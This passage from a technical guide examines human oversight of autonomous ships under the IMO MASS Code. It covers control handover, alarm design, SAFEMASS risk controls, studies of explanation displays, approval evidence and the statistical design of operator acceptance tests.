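2. The screen shows the mode, course, speed and rudder angle that the operator will inherit.
3. The operator confirms.
4. Control passes, and every station shows who has it.

The automation keeps steering until step 3. This suits a planned handover, but IMO also expects an override to be simple, immediate and independent of the system it overrides. The owner therefore needs a second way to transfer control in an emergency, one that takes effect at once and then triggers an announcement at every station. The crew of *John S. McCain* had a fast way to transfer control, but it didn't trigger such an announcement.

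IMO expects a MASS to be able to notify its operators when it enters a fallback state and while it remains in one. The Code has no equally explicit provision for the return to normal operation, which is the change that confused the operator in the worked example of mode confusion. An owner should ensure that the ship announces both the entry into a fallback state and the return to normal operation.

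IMO's principles for alarms are to give one alert per situation where practicable, to include enough information for the operator to understand the consequences, and to keep high-priority alerts to a minimum. But too much filtering can hide important warnings. On the morning of 23 March 2019, the generators of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* set off 18 low-oil alarms, each of which cleared within seconds. That afternoon the ship lost power in a storm off Norway with 1,373 people on board. A filter that removed alarms that clear themselves would have hidden this pattern. The system could instead have counted the repeats and raised the alarm's priority.

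### The SAFEMASS risk control options

SAFEMASS calls a single safeguard a risk control measure and a group of them a risk control option. Øie and colleagues developed measures for the basic events in their fault trees and grouped the measures into four options for each part of the study.

| Part | Aim of the option | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable communication with other vessels | Standard marine phrases, radio traffic that the operator can hear away from the bridge, an MRC for failed communication |
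| 1 | An operator who can reach the bridge in time | A portable alarm fixed to the work clothes, rules for when to be near the bridge, cross-training |
| 1 | Operators who can manage unfamiliar and complex tasks | Simulator training, regular manual steering, notice of what the automation is about to do |
| 1 | Redundant and reliable systems | A separate system for entering the MRC, self-diagnosis, no software updates under way |
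| 2 | Reliable navigation systems | Several independent types of sensor, tests after every software update |
| 2 | Operators who can catch navigation failures | A view of the whole fleet that remains visible during work on one ship |
| 2 | A ROC that is always available | A backup workstation elsewhere, an off-duty operator on call |
| 2 | An MRC within reach of every ship | A button that sends the whole fleet into an MRC |

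The options are not numbered in order of priority, and the teams did not test them. In a Dutch study of inland vessels, MARIN took a similar approach and listed 11 key risk areas with corresponding risk control options. Lists like these are a good starting point, but an owner still has to find out which measures work on a particular ship.

Three of the Part 1 measures limit the damage when the operator or the navigation software fails. The first is a separate system that takes over in a critical situation and either restores normal operation or enters the MRC. Øie and colleagues recommend it because navigation software may not detect its own errors. However, if both systems use the same radar picture, neither will avoid a boat that the radar missed. The designers must also decide which system takes priority if the two send conflicting commands to the rudder.

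The second measure lets operators order the ship into the MRC when they doubt the automation. Without it, they must either trust a manoeuvre that looks wrong or steer by hand. In the fault tree example, wrong overrides and failed rescues together caused 595 collisions in 100,000 dangerous encounters. If operators ordered the MRC in half of the cases that would otherwise have been harmful overrides, and one in ten of these orders still ended in a collision, the total would fall to about 372. But the MRC is not always safe. Slowing down halfway through a correct turn could leave the ship in the other vessel's path, so the system that carries out the order has to take the traffic into account.

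The third measure is an automatic MRC if the operator does not act within a set time. That time is hard to set. In the night-time crossing, the operator has 10 minutes from the alarm. If the ship needs 4 minutes to slow down enough, the fallback must start within 6 minutes of the alarm. The nearer operator reaches the bridge after 5 minutes and needs 3 more to understand the situation. The ship therefore starts to slow down while the operator is still working out whether it will pass ahead, and the change in speed can make a correct projection wrong.

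An alarm at 8 miles would solve this for the nearer operator, because the fallback would then start after 11 minutes and the operator needs only 9, including a minute to act. Alternatively, the bridge display could count down to the fallback and let the operator postpone it once. Acknowledging the portable alarm should not stop the countdown, or an operator could cancel the fallback from the engine room and keep working.

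The fleet-wide measures in Part 2 have a similar side effect. Øie and colleagues suggest that a critical event on one ship should automatically send the others into an MRC. This frees the operator to deal with the emergency, but it puts three ships into an unusual mode at once, perhaps with one of them in a traffic lane. A single false trigger would do the same. The analyst should include both the automatic trigger and the button in the hazard analysis, like any other function.

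### What experiments say about explanation displays

A transparent display shows what the automation has detected, how it interprets the situation and what it plans to do. In the largest of the recent experiments on ship navigation, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, 2024). Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situational awareness and task performance but not mental workload, and concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision.

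The experiment detected no effect on workload, which is encouraging because extra information could easily have made the task harder. But with 34 people, it may have missed a small effect. The navigators were also asked only to interpret the display, not to decide whether to override the system after being called to a dark bridge.

Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, tested a more selective kind of explanation. Their display compares the planned manoeuvre with an alternative, such as keeping to the original route, and gives one reason why the plan is better. The software scores every possible manoeuvre on seven costs and chooses the one with the lowest total. The display then reports the cost on which the plan beats the alternative by the most. This simplified example uses invented scores:

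| Cost | Planned turn to starboard | Original route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 2 | 9 | −7 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Deviation from the planned course | 3 | 0 | +3 |
| **Total** | **5** | **11** | **−6** |

The largest gain is in collision risk, which the display would express in terms a navigator can use, such as a passing distance of 1 mile instead of 0.2.

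Four experienced officers each judged four encounters in a simulator and decided whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre. The explanations helped them understand what the manoeuvre was meant to achieve, and were especially valuable in encounters with several vessels. But they could also add to the workload, so Jose and colleagues suggest showing them on demand or only in certain situations. In their review, Zhang and colleagues propose a display that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts the explanation to suit it. But a display that changes by itself could give the operator one more thing to keep track of.

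The method reports only the criteria on which the plan scores better than the alternative, so the operator never sees the alternative's advantages. It also relies on the software's picture of the traffic, which Jose and colleagues assumed to be perfect. If the software has missed a boat, the display may give a convincing reason for a course that would hit it. Explanations may therefore reduce justified overrides as well as mistaken ones.

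A simpler idea is to show how confident the software is. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, attached a confidence score to some recommendations from a reliable but imperfect collision avoidance aid. They hoped this would help people judge when to follow the aid, but the paper's title suggests it did not work as intended.

Alerts could also use touch. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), researchers at Cranfield University had 18 people monitor ground and air vehicles for hazards. Touch signals improved self-rated awareness, even without a visual display, and did not increase workload. However, these ratings may not reflect hazards that participants never noticed. A vibrating alarm might suit a noisy engine room, but it still needs a trial there.

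None of these experiments shows that a display makes harmful overrides less common. Jose and colleagues came closest by asking for a decision each time, but 16 decisions from four people are too few to tell.

### What approvers ask for

IMO expects anyone responsible for managing a MASS to be able to understand its outputs, check its decisions and intervene. The next table pairs the main provisions with evidence an approver could reasonably request. The right-hand column is a suggestion, not part of the Code.

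| Provision in the Code | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Operators can understand and interpret what the system tells them | In a frozen simulator trial, they explain what the ship is doing and why |
| Operators have ample time and sufficient information to establish situational awareness | Measured response times, including the slowest, compared with the time budget |
| The override is simple, independent and immediate | It works while the navigation software is frozen |
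| Only one location can have control at a time, and both the ship and the ROC show which | Transfers during which the data link fails halfway |
| The display sorts alerts by ship, and an operator can pass a ship's alerts to another station | Two ships that call for help together |
| Logs record automated decisions, and the owner keeps the data for at least 30 days | Somebody who was not there reconstructs a trial from the log |

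The master remains responsible throughout, so IMO expects the master to receive alerts at all times and to have enough time to become familiar with the situation before taking command. Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, warns of a "capability gap", in which a master has the responsibility but not the information, time or means to act on it. This gap can also arise in rescue at sea, because a master ashore still has a duty to help people in distress but can do so only if the ship carries equipment that works without a crew.

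Remote operators need qualifications at least equal to those under the international convention on seafarers' training (STCW). They also need assessed training in remote operation, familiarisation with each ship and, as appropriate, drills. When an operator renews a certificate, the authorities may accept time in a ROC in place of time at sea. This makes it easier to keep experienced operators, but an operator could then hold a valid certificate for many years without handling a ship from its bridge. It would be sensible to accept ROC time only from operators who also practise regularly in a simulator.

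Classification societies provide more detail. Øie and colleagues applied the 2018 edition of CG-0264, DNV's class guideline for autonomous and remotely operated ships. DNV also has a competence standard for remote operators, ST-0324. The owner and approver should agree in writing which editions apply, because an analysis based on the 2018 guideline may not meet current expectations.

IMO sets no numerical pass mark for the operator. The owner agrees the criteria with the maritime administration of the country where the ship is registered, and writes a plan for testing against them. Simulation can be part of the tests but should not replace full-scale trials. Remote operators should take part in the tests before certification. A provisional certificate allows the ship to start work, with extra safeguards, while testing continues.

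The experience-building phase that IMO is now planning could show whether these arrangements work in service. Neves da Luz argues that it should do more than count voyages without accidents. There may be more to learn from near misses, failed interventions, transfers between ROCs, simultaneous alerts from several ships, and software updates that change who does what.

### An acceptance test for the night-time crossing

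Suppose an owner wants to claim that operators fail in fewer than 5 per cent of calls to the bridge. Rearranging the earlier formula for trials without a failure gives the number of independent trials needed for 95 per cent confidence:

*number of trials = log(0.05) ÷ log(1 − failure rate)*

For a failure rate of 0.05, this gives 58.4, so the owner needs 59 trials. One possible test looks like this:

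| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Operators | 59 qualified mariners, trained as they would be for the real ship, none of whom helped to design it |
| Setting | One simulated four-hour watch each, with routine work in a room four minutes from the bridge |
| Encounter | A vessel from port holds its course, and the alarm sounds at 6 miles at a time the operator does not know in advance |
| Variations | Weather, background traffic and the other vessel's speed, within the limits for an empty bridge |
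| Pass | The operator is in effective control when the vessels are 2 miles apart, and they pass at least half a mile apart |
| Result | The claim stands only if all 59 pass |

This test is hard on good operators. If they really fail in only 1 per cent of calls, they still have just a 55 per cent chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. A longer test can allow for some failures without weakening the claim:

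| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true failure rate is 5% | Chance of passing if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 5% | 87% |

The owner must choose a row before the first trial. Even if the true failure rate is 5 per cent, an owner who keeps repeating the 59-trial test has about a 22 per cent chance of getting a pass within five attempts. If operators fail and the owner changes the display, the new design needs a new test, and the approver should see the results of both tests.

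Testing fewer people several times each would be cheaper but would weaken the evidence. Suppose 5 per cent of mariners trust the software so much that they always stay away from the bridge, and the others never fail. If 20 people do three trials each, there is a 36 per cent chance that the group includes none of these mariners and passes all 60 trials. If 60 people do one trial each, the chance is 5 per cent.

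Mixing scenarios also weakens the claim. If the owner divides 60 trials equally among five types of encounter, each type gets only 12, and 12 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent for that type. The owner should run all 60 trials on the most important encounter and present results for the other types as checks for obvious problems.

The same test has far too few trials to show that harmful overrides are rare. In the fault tree example, operators caused a collision by overriding the automation in 0.5 per cent of dangerous encounters in which it was working. To support a claim that the rate is lower than that, the owner would need 598 trials without a failure. Fifty-nine trials without a failure could not rule out a rate of nearly 5 per cent. At that rate, operators would cause about five times as many collisions as the ship would have if nobody could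 intervene. Few owners could find 598 operators, but an owner can still run a smaller trial to find out why people override the automation, remove those causes, and use the ship's log to count overrides in service.

### Whether to count the operator as a safeguard

There is a good case for not counting the operator as a safeguard in the risk assessment. IMO wants safeguards to consist mainly of independent layers, but an operator often uses the same data as the automation and can switch off the automation's fallback. Øie and colleagues cite Bainbridge's ironies of automation, in which designers leave people with the problems that the designers could not automate. They recommend checking at the design stage, for each scenario, whether the operator can realistically act as a backup.

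The case for crediting the operator as a safeguard is that people can deal with situations nobody specified. The COLREGs require this, because a ship may have to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Øie and colleagues expect this kind of seamanship to be difficult to build into software. An owner who gets no credit for a capable operator also has less reason to pay for good displays and training.

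An operator who is not listed as a safeguard can still override the system. The assessment should therefore always include the harm an operator can do, and give credit only for rescues that trials support. An operator who passes the test above gets credit for a 5 per cent failure rate, and only in conditions similar to those of the test.

The most convincing design meets its safety target even when the assessment gives the operator no credit for preventing accidents and includes overrides that make things worse. If the ship needs the operator to meet the target, the approver should allow an empty bridge only in the conditions tested. Here, those are one vessel that fails to give way, an alarm at 6 miles and an operator no more than four minutes from the bridge.
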